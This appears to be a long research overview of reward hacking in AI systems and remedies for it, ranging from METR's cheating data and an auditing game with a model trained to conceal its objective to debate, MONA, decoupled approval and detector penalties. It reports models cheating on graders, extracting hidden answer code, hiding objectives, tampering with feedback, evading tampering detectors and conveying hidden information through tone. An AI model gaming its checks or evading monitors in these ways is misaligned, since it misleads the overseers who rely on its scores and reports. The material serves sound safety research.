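METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task disallows, instead of solving the task as expected. This covers exploiting weak tests as well as trying to find or alter the grader. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same agent software.

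Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, fails 30 and cheats on 20. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 62.5% if we drop those runs and 70% if cheating counts as success. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved any of the 20 tasks honestly, which may be too harsh. Dropping the runs assumes that those tasks are about as hard as the rest, but a model may cheat mostly where honest work is difficult. Counting cheating as success gives credit for it as if it were the skill the test was meant to measure.

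In METR's data, dropping the cheating runs also left several informative long tasks with no results, which helps explain the very wide interval. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI supplied.

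The first two treatments depend on detecting the cheating, since an undetected cheat would count as a success. METR also thinks that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A lower rate in a later model would therefore be ambiguous. METR took the openness of GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour as partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would detect worse tendencies too. If future models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection. (OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post, though METR says that it did not change its conclusions in response.)

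### Warning signs before the cheating starts

Comparing scores detects exploitation only after it has begun. Beigi and colleagues looked for earlier signs in *proxy reward internalisation*, their term for a learned ability to judge whether a solution is correct, predict whether the grader will accept it, and identify loopholes that let wrong solutions pass.

They measured this ability by giving saved versions of the model the same set of programming tasks and solutions. Without showing it the scores, they asked the model whether each solution was correct, whether the grader would accept it, and what might explain any difference. Two other language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated its replies from 0 to 5, and people checked a sample of the ratings.

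| What appeared | Approximate training step |
|---|---|
| Assessing correctness | 27 |
| Predicting what the grader accepts | 47 |
| Reasoning about loopholes | 103 |
| Sustained hacking | 164 |

The researchers then computed the share of hacked solutions for which the model's replies rated at least 4 on all three abilities. This combined score predicted later hacking better than current behaviour alone. Among versions that hacked less than 5% of the time, those with a high score were hacking 37% of the time 20 steps later. Versions that already hacked 15 to 30% of the time but had a low score were hacking 25% of the time after the same number of steps.

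Reading the model's written reasoning would have revealed less than direct questions did, because it left out about a third of the reasoning about loopholes that those questions brought out. In its written reasoning, the model treated 82% of hacked solutions as correct at step 40 but only 14% at step 200, when it acknowledged in 74% of cases that the output was wrong. In one example, it wrote that the program did not sort the list but would still pass the tests.

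The questions themselves may account for some of this. A model that answers well when asked about loopholes might never have considered them while writing a program. To test whether the three abilities contribute to hacking, Beigi and colleagues found directions in the network's internal activity associated with them and removed those directions. Hacking fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary coding fell only from 0.61 to 0.59. But ordinary failures under the flawed grader also rose, so removing the directions did not simply turn hacks into correct solutions.

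The forecasts may not apply to other kinds of work, because the study used only programming tasks and loopholes that the researchers chose. But they suggest that developers should question saved versions of a model during training even when its hacking rate is still low.

### A model trained to hide its objective

Questioning a model works only if its answers are informative. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to exploit biases in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so, and four teams then tried to discover its hidden objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a copy of the model from Llama 3.3 70B, and describe both the copy and the original auditing game in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

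They trained the copy in three stages:

1. It learned from artificial documents describing about 50 supposed biases of reward models, such as a liking for film recommendations or needless decimal places.
2. It trained on pairs of answers, with the preferred answer exploiting more of these biases. The researchers left five biases out of this stage.
3. It trained to conceal its objective, on pairs in which one answer revealed the objective and the preferred one did not.

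The second stage also made the model exploit the five omitted biases more often. It had seen descriptions of these biases in reward models but had not been trained to exploit them. The training seems to have taught the model to act on whatever it had learned about reward models, since a set of separate habits would not easily explain this result.

To test whether the model would reveal its objective, Sheshadri and colleagues had Claude interrogate it in 100 conversations after each stage. The interrogations succeeded before the third stage but almost never afterwards, even when Claude already knew the objective. They also tried two indirect methods, having the model write the user's side of a conversation and having it continue a passage about an assistant with strange habits. In the original auditing game, these methods had revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples,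 respectively, but they essentially failed with the copy.

The model's behaviour was still visible. It gave a user odds of "1:28" alongside a percentage and ended an explanation of photosynthesis by recommending documentaries. When the user asked why it had included odds, the version trained to conceal its objective said they were a helpful way to express probabilities. An auditor could have measured such habits with the matched pairs used to audit reward models, without relying on the model's explanation.

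The researchers also examined the network with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks its internal activity into features that are easier to interpret. One feature was active both when the model exploited different biases and when it read the documents describing them. But in the original Llama model, the same feature responded mainly to technical subjects such as chemistry. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run an auditing game with their copy, so they don't know whether finding this feature would have led a team to the objective.

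### Does a trained system pursue reward or repeat habits?

Researchers disagree about what training against a grader produces when nobody deliberately trains in an objective. Some think the system learns to work out what will score well and do that. Others think it learns a collection of habits that were rewarded in training and repeats them even when they no longer are. The difference matters because a habit may be annoying but predictable, while a system that pursues reward could find new ways to get it.

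| What changes | If the system pursues reward | If it repeats habits |
|---|---|---|
| Its information about the grader, with no new rewards | Its behaviour changes to suit the grader | Its behaviour stays the same |
| An old trick stops working | It drops the trick and tries something else | It keeps using the trick until further training removes it |
| It meets an unfamiliar grader | It looks for that grader's weaknesses | It tries tricks that worked on earlier graders |

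Beigi and colleagues changed the reward partway through training, but their results fit both views. When they closed two of the three loopholes, 85 to 91% of the remaining hacks used the one still open. The system could have been pursuing reward, but further training would also have strengthened whichever habit was still rewarded.

The researchers also switched the model to the complete tests. Hacking fell from 40% to 3%, but the model's answers to questions about the grader hardly changed. When they restored the flawed tests after 80 steps, hacking reached 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps in the original training. Either knowledge of the grader or a suppressed habit might explain the quick return. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change what a model has learned about its grader without rewarding the model for anything new.

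Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models target their grader in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a joint project between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They call a model *reward-seeking* if its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking. A model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped may be hacking from habit, while a reward-seeker may behave well as long as good behaviour scores highest.

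Their method trains two copies of a model on artificial articles and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, graders reward one way of writing a loop in Python, called a list comprehension, and the developers prefer an ordinary for-loop. In the second copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. If $f$ is the use of list comprehensions, $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the developers, then

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f,\, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},\, D_f)$$

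If a model uses list comprehensions 70% of the time regardless of what it has read, the gap is zero. If the first copy uses them 90% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 70 points in the grader's favour. A negative gap means the model follows the developers.

The test requires the documents to describe a conflict between the grader and the developers. If the documents said only that graders reward list comprehensions, a model might use them more because it inferred that users wanted them, or because it had read so much about them.

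Højmark and colleagues applied the method to several versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on. The gap stayed small when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers, so the models hadn't just become more responsive to any authority.

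The same pattern appeared in tests of honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but couldn't finish the task without it. What the model had read about graders affected whether it kept its promise much more in the late version than in the early one. A model may therefore score well on an honesty test only because it expects the test to reward honesty.

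*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tests its method on models with known tendencies. The researchers trained three models, one to favour the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership, and on short Python tasks the method correctly identified which authority each model favoured. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that another organisation had trained to hack its rewards. Its average shift towards the grader was 86%, compared with 33% for the unmodified model. A second model trained to hack, based on Kimi K2.5, shifted far less.

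This is the best evidence so far that some models adapt to what they believe about a grader. It doesn't establish that reward is their final goal, since a model might seek a high score to protect some other aim. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both cases. The o3 versions also lacked the safety training that a released model receives.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the scorer worked, not at stealing answer keys. This also fits the pursuit of reward better than a habit of copying answers.

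Other behaviour looks more like habit than an attempt to satisfy the grader. Many assistants keep using stock phrases after a user objects to them, although a system trying to please that user would stop. In OpenAI's models, the word "goblin" similarly spread to samples generated without the personality that had been rewarded for using it.

Ordinary use is also evidence that these systems don't pursue reward everywhere. A model that treated every request as a graded test would waste much of its time looking for graders and answer keys that don't exist, and would be nearly useless for open-ended work such as discussing how to design a program. Yet people use these models for such work every day. Users could be overlooking some cheating, particularly when they leave a model to work alone for hours and check only the result.

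Models most likely pursue reward in situations that resemble graded tests and show a few leftover habits elsewhere. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same task with and without signs of a grader. They would need to vary the task's length and level of supervision independently of those signs, because graded tasks also tend to be long and unsupervised, and either trait might cause the cheating. They should also test whether a model stops using a trick when told that it no longer works.

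### Does each training signal produce its own kind of failure?

In 2026, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed that the way a language model fails depends on which signal trained it.

| Training signal | Predicted failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating text | Human vices such as jealousy and spite | Microsoft's Bing chatbot urging a journalist to leave his wife in 2023 |
| Human approval | Flattery | The GPT-4o update of April 2025 |
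| Automatic checks | Satisfying the letter of the task by any means | Cheating on tests with an automatic scorer |
| Approval from another model | Overselling work and hiding its faults | Coding assistants that report success on unfinished work |

Companies combine these signals, and Byrnes expects the same model to fail in different ways depending on which kind of grading a situation resembles.

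The evidence doesn't support four distinct kinds of failure, but the classification is plausible as a guide to where to look first. Flattery can't change the result of a unit test, so training a policy only on unit tests is unlikely to teach it to flatter. A judging model that reads the work can reject an absurdly literal solution that would pass a test.

Human approval and model approval are especially hard to separate. Wen and colleagues trained policies on rewards meant to imitate human judgement, and the policies produced arguments with invented evidence and programs whose faults were harder to find. Human raters judged the robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball. Byrnes's scheme associates these deceptions with judging models. Judging models can also reward flattery, and those that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose flattering answers more often than people did. What a grader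 can check seems to matter more than whether it is a person or a model.

Sycophancy doesn't begin with human approval either. Yao and colleagues found that models trained only to continue text already deferred to claims in their prompts. Byrnes could reply that deference is one of the human vices that models learn by imitation. That would preserve the first row of the table, but people also flatter, cheat and lie, so almost any failure could then be attributed to imitation.

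Failures can also spread beyond the kind of task that produced them. Beigi and colleagues gave their saved models a published set of questions unrelated to programming and measured how often the answers were misaligned. The models' scores for proxy reward internalisation accounted for 77% of the variation in these rates, and rose about 45 steps before the rates did. This is only a correlation, and both measures rose during training. But if automatic checks did cause the misaligned answers, the same signal produced failures in two rows of the table.

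Developers often train one model to imitate another's outputs. If the imitated model learned to cheat on automatic checks, the imitator may learn to cheat from those outputs alone. The scheme would then have to classify the imitator by both its own training signal and how its training text was produced.

If a program has to pass unit tests and also satisfy a judging model, training will remove tricks that fail either one. The remaining failures should be incorrect programs that pass the tests and look reasonable to the judge. Byrnes's account instead predicts that the system will switch between literal-minded cheating and overselling, depending on what seems to be grading it.

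Researchers could compare these predictions by training copies of one model on the same tasks, some with unit tests, some with a judging model and some with both. Reviewers who didn't know which copy wrote each program would then classify its faults. If the copies trained with both graders mostly produced faults that neither grader could detect, adding a second grader would have made failures rarer but the remaining ones harder to find.

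## Choosing a remedy

A remedy has to address how a system gets its score. If a classifier relies on the markers in an X-ray, more careful labelling won't help, because the labels were already correct, but more varied X-rays might. If raters approve false answers, however, more varied prompts would only train the policy to mislead them on more subjects.

### Proxies in the inputs

When developers know the proxy, they can change the data so that it stops predicting the label. The usual waterbird dataset has 4,795 training pictures, and 95% of the birds of each kind appear against the matching background. Only 56 pictures show a waterbird on land. Developers can discard pictures until all four combinations of bird and background are equally common, which leaves 224 pictures. Alternatively, they can keep every picture and give the rare ones more weight. In 2021, Idrissi and colleagues found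 that simple balancing like this did about as well as more elaborate methods on several standard datasets.

Balancing lowers accuracy wherever the proxy still predicts the label, as the proxy did for Zech and colleagues' pneumonia networks at the hospitals that supplied their training data.

*Group distributionally robust optimisation*, which Sagawa, Koh and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2019, keeps the data and changes what training minimises. Ordinary training minimises the average loss. This method minimises the loss $\ell$ in whichever subgroup $g$ is worst off:

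$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim g}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big]$$

In the earlier example, where the proxy is right 95% of the time and the intended feature 90%, this objective favours the predictor that follows the intended feature, because the one that follows the proxy is always wrong where the proxy misleads. The favoured predictor's average accuracy is five points lower.

The method can fail when a large network fits every training picture almost perfectly, because the training loss is then close to zero in all subgroups and there is no worst-off group to improve. On the waterbirds, a network trained in the ordinary way correctly classified 60% of new pictures in the worst subgroup. The new objective raised this to 77%, and adding a strong penalty on large weights, which makes it harder for the network to memorise the rare pictures, raised it to 85%.

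*Last-layer retraining* takes less computation. The last layer of a classifier assigns weights to the features that the earlier layers extract. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson found in 2022 that ordinary training often extracts the intended feature well but gives it too little weight. They kept the earlier layers and refitted only the last one on a small balanced set, which takes minutes on one processor. Accuracy in the worst waterbird subgroup rose from 75% to 93%, though their ordinary network was already more accurate on this subgroup than the one in the 2019 study. The method can't help if the earlier layers never extracted the intended feature, which may happen when the proxy is much simpler than the intended feature.

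All of these methods need somebody to name the proxy and record it, though last-layer retraining needs this only for the small balanced set. *Invariant risk minimisation*, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, needs no named proxy. It needs data from several environments, such as hospitals, in which the proxy predicts the label to different degrees. Training looks for a representation $\Phi$ of the input on which a single final classifier $w$ is the best choice in every environment $e$:

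$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{w'} R_e(w'\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

Here $R_e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. If a hospital's markers predict pneumonia strongly at one site and weakly at another, no single weight for them is best at both sites, so the representation should leave them out.

The original demonstration used coloured digits. Colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test. A model trained the ordinary way classified 17% of the test digits correctly, and one trained with the new method classified 67% correctly. A model using shape alone could achieve at most 75%.

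Later work was less encouraging. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski showed in 2020 that even in a simple linear model, the method can fail unless there are more environments than dimensions of proxy features. With more complex models, it can still rely on the proxy when the test data differ enough from the training data, which is the case it was designed for. The same year, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared methods on seven datasets and found that carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as any of them. The method also would not necessarily reject a proxy that predicts the label in every environment, such as the chest tube in X-rays of collapsed lungs.

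If developers don't know what the proxy is, collecting data from more places is a better first step than training with a special objective. They will need those data anyway to test whether the problem is gone.

### Giving the judge more to go on

The same rebalancing works on preference data. If a reward model scores long answers too highly, its training data needs comparisons that pair a short, good answer with a long, bad one. But the policy has to be able to write such answers. The mitigations Hahm and colleagues tried failed partly because their policy could not.

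Rebalancing can't help when judges choose wrongly because they don't see the error. The most direct remedy is to give them what they lack, such as more time, the source text or the record of what an assistant's tools returned. This takes money and expert time, and it fails when no available judge could check the work even with all the evidence.

In *debate*, one copy of a model proposes an answer and another attacks it, to help a weaker judge decide. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this on competition-style mathematics problems. "RLAIF" is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces human raters. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, kept frozen.

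Each round works as follows:

1. The solver writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads it and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is the rest. With six votes of eight, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

The same network plays both roles and learns from both. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure what was happening.

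Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to add text impersonating the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such text. The judge's verdicts shrank from around 3,000 words to 500 and grew more superficial. With a critic, the judge's decisions tracked whether solutions were correct for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

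| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers as the reward | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge and the correct answers, but that gap was under five points to begin with. The steadiness matters more, because developers who use an AI judge for lack of correct answers can't see when accuracy peaks and so can't stop there.

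Debate took more training steps to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch trained the solver. Debate also gave the policy a new way to exploit the judge. In early runs without a length limit, critiques grew long and the critic won almost every time because the judge favoured verbosity. Limits of 50 to 150 words fixed this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will exploit the judge unless developers restrain it. They cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver's accuracy rose but the critic won with spurious objections.

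When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply to the critique then raised accuracy nearly to that of debate with the ordinary judge. Instructions to be honest had little effect. The researchers told some critics to confirm correct solutions, but late in training those critics rarely did, because it reduced their reward.

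Mathematics is an easy case for critics because they can point to a wrong line. Nobody has shown that critics provide the same benefit for advice or political questions, where a sycophantic answer may contain no wrong line.

### Paying for surprisingly common answers

If an assistant has learned the right answer but drops it when a user disagrees, what it has learned might be enough to correct it. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) applies this idea with a reward based on the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that Dražen Prelec published in 2004 for surveys whose answers nobody can check.

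The model answers one true/false question 64 times, always with the same user pressing the same opinion. Each response also predicts how common the answer "true" will be. Let $s_a$ be the share of the group that gave answer $a$, $p_{i,a}$ the share that response $i$ predicted, and $\bar p_a$ the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. A response that answers $a_i$ earns

$$r_i = \ln\frac{s_{a_i}}{\bar p_{a_i}} + \sum_a s_a \ln\frac{p_{i,a}}{s_a}$$

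The first term rewards an answer that is more common than the group predicted. The second is never positive, and is zero only when the prediction in the response matches the group's answers exactly.

Suppose the user insists that a false statement is true, 60% of the responses say "false", and all of them predict an even split. The first term gives "false" a score of $\ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.18$ and "true" a score of $\ln(0.4/0.5) = -0.22$. Every response also loses 0.02 for the inaccurate prediction, so the totals are 0.16 and −0.24. Training therefore makes "false" more likely without needing a label for the correct answer.

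The rule favours honest answers because the way one response leans is evidence of how the others lean. A response that leans towards "false" should predict more "false" answers than one that leans towards "true". The group's average prediction combines both, so it tends to be too low for whichever answer the model favours. An honest response is likely to give that answer, while one that copies the user gives it only if the user happens to favour it too. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, in large groups with well-calibrated predictions, copying the user earns strictly less on average than answering honestly.

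Without calibrated predictions, the rule can reward sycophancy. If the user's pressure moves 70% of the group to "true" while everyone still predicts an even split, agreeing scores 0.25 and the honest answer scores -0.59. The second term is meant to correct the predictions, and the bonus for agreeing disappears as they approach 70%. In four of the five truth-serum runs with different weights on the two terms, sycophancy rose early in training. When the researchers dropped the second term, the model ended up giving the same answer every time.

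With the full reward, SmolLM3, a small open model, changed its answer under pressure on 4% of test questions, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. But the true/false results changed little on three of the five models tested. Rewarding accurate predictions alone also worked nearly as well on SmolLM3, which the theory doesn't explain, since that part of the reward doesn't depend on the answer.

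The method also used about 80 times as much computation as ordinary supervised training on questions where the user's opinion was unrelated to the correct answer, and that simpler training cut the flips to 1%. Developers who have correct answers should therefore train on them and keep the truth serum for questions where they have none. Even there, it can recover only what the model already believes, so the reward will preserve the error if the model is confidently wrong.

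The number of changed answers can also be misleading. A model that outputs "true" for every input never changes its answer. Two runs collapsed in this way, as shown by their accuracy of about 50% on a balanced test.

### Cutting the path through the source

When a policy gains by changing its source, developers can stop rewarding it for the change. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn the frozen-source test into a training objective. They call a part of the world, such as a user's political opinions, *delicate* if designers can't easily say what they want it to be and deliberate influence could easily harm it.

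An ordinary objective scores an action $a$ with the delicate state $Z$ that the action brings about. A *path-specific objective* uses the state that some default action $\bar a$ would have left:

$$\text{ordinary: } U(a, Z_a) \qquad\qquad \text{path-specific: } U(a, Z_{\bar a})$$

The action can still earn reward in every other way. In one toy problem, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. The ordinary agent pushes the person into the water and collects 10 points. The path-specific agent gains nothing by pushing, because the objective treats the person as still standing there, so it takes the long way for 1 point. If the person falls in by accident, the agent does take the short path. It has no motive to change the delicate state but still responds when that state changes. (It has no motive to rescue anyone either.)

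Cutting a path can also remove plans that the user would welcome. For example, the recommender that earns a point per click might show 100 stories a month for two months. It can offer a mixed feed, a feed of mostly politics, or a beginner's course in astronomy followed by astronomy news. The user clicks on half of the political stories at first and 90% after a month of them. She clicks on 40 items in the course and, having learned the basics, on 80 of the news stories that follow, compared with 20 if she hadn't taken the course. The designers treat both her tastes and her knowledge as delicate, and the mixed feed is the default.

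| Plan | First month | Second month | Ordinary total | Second month, her mind as the mixed feed would leave it | Path-specific total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed feed | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Mostly politics | 50 | 90 | 140 | 50 | 100 |
| Astronomy course | 40 | 80 | 120 | 20 | 60 |

The ordinary recommender chooses politics. The path-specific recommender counts no gain from politics, because the 40 extra clicks came from changing her tastes. It also drops the astronomy course from second place to last, because the course's benefit came from changing her mind. Designers could restore the course by declaring that knowledge is not delicate, but they would then have to separate what she learned from what she came to like. This is the same difficulty that arises with teaching and deception.

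Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested the objective in the simulated news site built by Krueger and colleagues. Users' interests drifted less than under ordinary population-based training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. They still drifted because the simulation made users like whatever they saw, and even random recommendations changed their interests a little. The objective is therefore safe only if side effects on the delicate state are mostly harmless. It also requires an estimate of what the default would have done. Developers can't get this estimate from experiments alone when there is more than one step, so they need a good simulator or strong assumptions.

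### Asking about an action the agent did not take

*Decoupled approval* requires no model of the user's mind. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) have the policy draw two actions independently at each step. The agent carries out one, an overseer rates the other, and training uses only that rating.

Suppose one action presses a button that adds 10 to whatever rating arrives next. In ordinary training, the button earns its own 10 points, so the policy learns to press it. With decoupled approval, the 10 points go to whichever action the policy happened to ask about. If the true rating is $\delta(k)$ for the queried action $k$, and the corruption adds $c$, the average update is

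$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big]$$

The corruption drops out because $c$ doesn't depend on $k$, and $\nabla\log\pi(k)$ averages to zero.

The researchers tried this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks recorded the agent's feedback, so the agent could change the feedback by moving a block.

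| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Decoupling reduced tampering to the level of an agent with nothing to gain from it. But most of the improvement came from an earlier change, which replaced long-term reward with approval of single actions. Agents trained on approval of the action taken tampered only when they came across a block on their way to the apples.

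In this experiment, a network trained on the true reward gave the approval, and most developers will not have an overseer that good. The cancellation also fails if the corruption favours some actions over others. For example, if a feed has drawn a user into politics, she will rate political stories higher but not other stories, so the extra points would go to the stories that changed her. Decoupled approval is therefore a better remedy for score tampering than for influence on a person's tastes.

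### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, build on the same advantage of approving single actions. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the reward that follows it. MONA credits it only with its immediate reward $r^I_t$ and an overseer's approval $r^A_t$, which reflects how useful she expects the action to be later:

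$$\text{ordinary: } r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r^I_t + r^A_t$$

Under MONA, a policy can't gain by setting up a higher reward for later unless the overseer also thinks the set-up is a good idea. In the recommender example, the mixed feed and politics each earn 50 points in the first month, and the astronomy course earns 40. If an overseer adds 30 points for the course because she expects the user to value it, the course wins with 70.

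Researchers compared ordinary training with a method called MONA on two-step tasks, using Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one task, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests that almost any program would pass. MONA used the same rewards but did not credit the first step with reward from the second. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on held-out tests.

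In the other task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model never named the nationality but described the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than others, and its decisions followed the tone. Swapping the nationality in the application greatly reduced this model's score but made no difference when the model was trained with MONA.

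The clearest figures come from a grid world in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole but can block a camera and push in two. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) reports from the released data that ordinary training ended with 91.5% hacking and 7.7% intended behaviour, while MONA ended with no hacking and 99.9% intended behaviour.

That approval came from an exact calculation. When Heath replaced it with a learned approver, the best run still showed no hacking, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. These pilot runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so longer training might have improved the result or brought the hacking back. An agent that mostly fails at everything will also show no hacking, so developers need to measure success at the intended task as well as hacking.

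MONA also doesn't prevent one-step hacks, such as a flattering answer or a program that hard-codes the expected outputs. The policy can still gain by making an action look better to the overseer than it is, and it will miss good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a blunder.

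The overseer also has to give her approval before she sees the outcome. In the loan task, the researchers tried basing approval of each summary on the decision that a frozen copy of the model then made from it. The policy learned to signal the applicant's nationality to the frozen copy through the summary's tone, and the hacking returned. This requirement conflicts with a proposal by Liang and colleagues to help overmatched raters by showing them the simulated consequences of advice before they rate it. That should expose flattery, but it could also reward a policy for arranging consequences that look good. It therefore seems better to show raters the consequences when they judge single answers, and to have them judge without seeing the consequences in long tasks, where early steps can affect later evaluations.

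In January 2025, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and patch most reward hacking. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, that view seems outdated for agents that work for long periods with internet access.

### When a detector becomes part of the score

Many remedies take the simpler form of detecting bad behaviour and subtracting points for it. Shapira and colleagues' agreement penalty works this way, as does Wei and colleagues' penalty for misleading persuasion. The detector then becomes part of the recorded signal, so the policy can raise its score either by behaving better or by escaping detection.

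Suppose a trick earns 2 points, and a detector catches it 95% of the time and deducts 4. The trick now loses 1.8 points on average, so training removes it. A clumsier version that earns 1.5 points but is caught only 20% of the time still gains 0.7 on average. If the policy finds it, detections will fall by about four-fifths, and the penalty will look successful in the developers' records even though the trick continues.

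The apple-collecting agents provide the best evidence that this can happen. Uesato and colleagues trained a detector on examples of tampering, and on a separate agent it missed no episode that contained any. They then penalised a new agent whenever the detector suspected tampering, and ended the episode if it was more than 50% confident. The agent learned to alternate between the two blocks and move each a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes and escaped detection in 46%. (Ordinary agents tampered in 78%, but they varied by 20 points between runs, so the difference means little.)

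The same penalty helped when the agent could not manipulate its feedback. Tampering fell from 6% to 2%, with no meaningful loss in task performance. Those agents gained nothing by moving the blocks and presumably bumped into them by accident, so they had no reason to look for a way around the detector.

The loan experiment shows that a monitor can miss hidden reasoning, but not that the penalty caused the model to hide it. The model learned to use nationality without alerting the monitor. But in one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still left nationality out and conveyed it through tone. The researchers think the original model was already reluctant to mention nationality.

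Results with language models are mixed. Wei and colleagues' penalty appeared to reduce misleading persuasion, but the filter in Williams and colleagues' booking task replaced one form of deception with another.

The problem seems serious when the behaviour still earns a high reward and the policy can learn a version that the detector misses. Developers should therefore first remove that reward where they can, then penalise what remains. A penalty on something a program can measure exactly, like the word limit in debate, is much harder to evade than one based on a judgement about honesty. A detector that keeps learning may also remain more effective than a fixed one. In early experiments by Kenton and colleagues, frozen critics did no better than no critic.

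Whatever developers penalise, they also need a second detector or a panel of people. They need to keep the verdicts, like the scores from hidden tests, out of both training and the choice between versions of the policy.

### From diagnosis to remedy

| Diagnosis | First remedy | Check that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on a known proxy in its inputs | Balance the data, or retrain the last layer on a balanced set | Accuracy in the worst subgroup, and edits to the proxy alone |
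| Relies on an unknown proxy | Collect data from more sites | Accuracy at a site kept out of training |
| Reward model overpays a feature | Add comparisons in which the feature and quality conflict | Matched pairs that people also judge |
| Judge misses errors | Give the judge more time and evidence, then try debate | False positive rate on questions with known answers |
| Drops right answers under pressure | Train on examples where the user's opinion is unrelated to the truth; without labels, try the truth serum | Changed answers and accuracy together |
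| Gains by changing its source | Stop rewarding the change, or approve each step before its outcome | Score with the source frozen, and success at the intended task |
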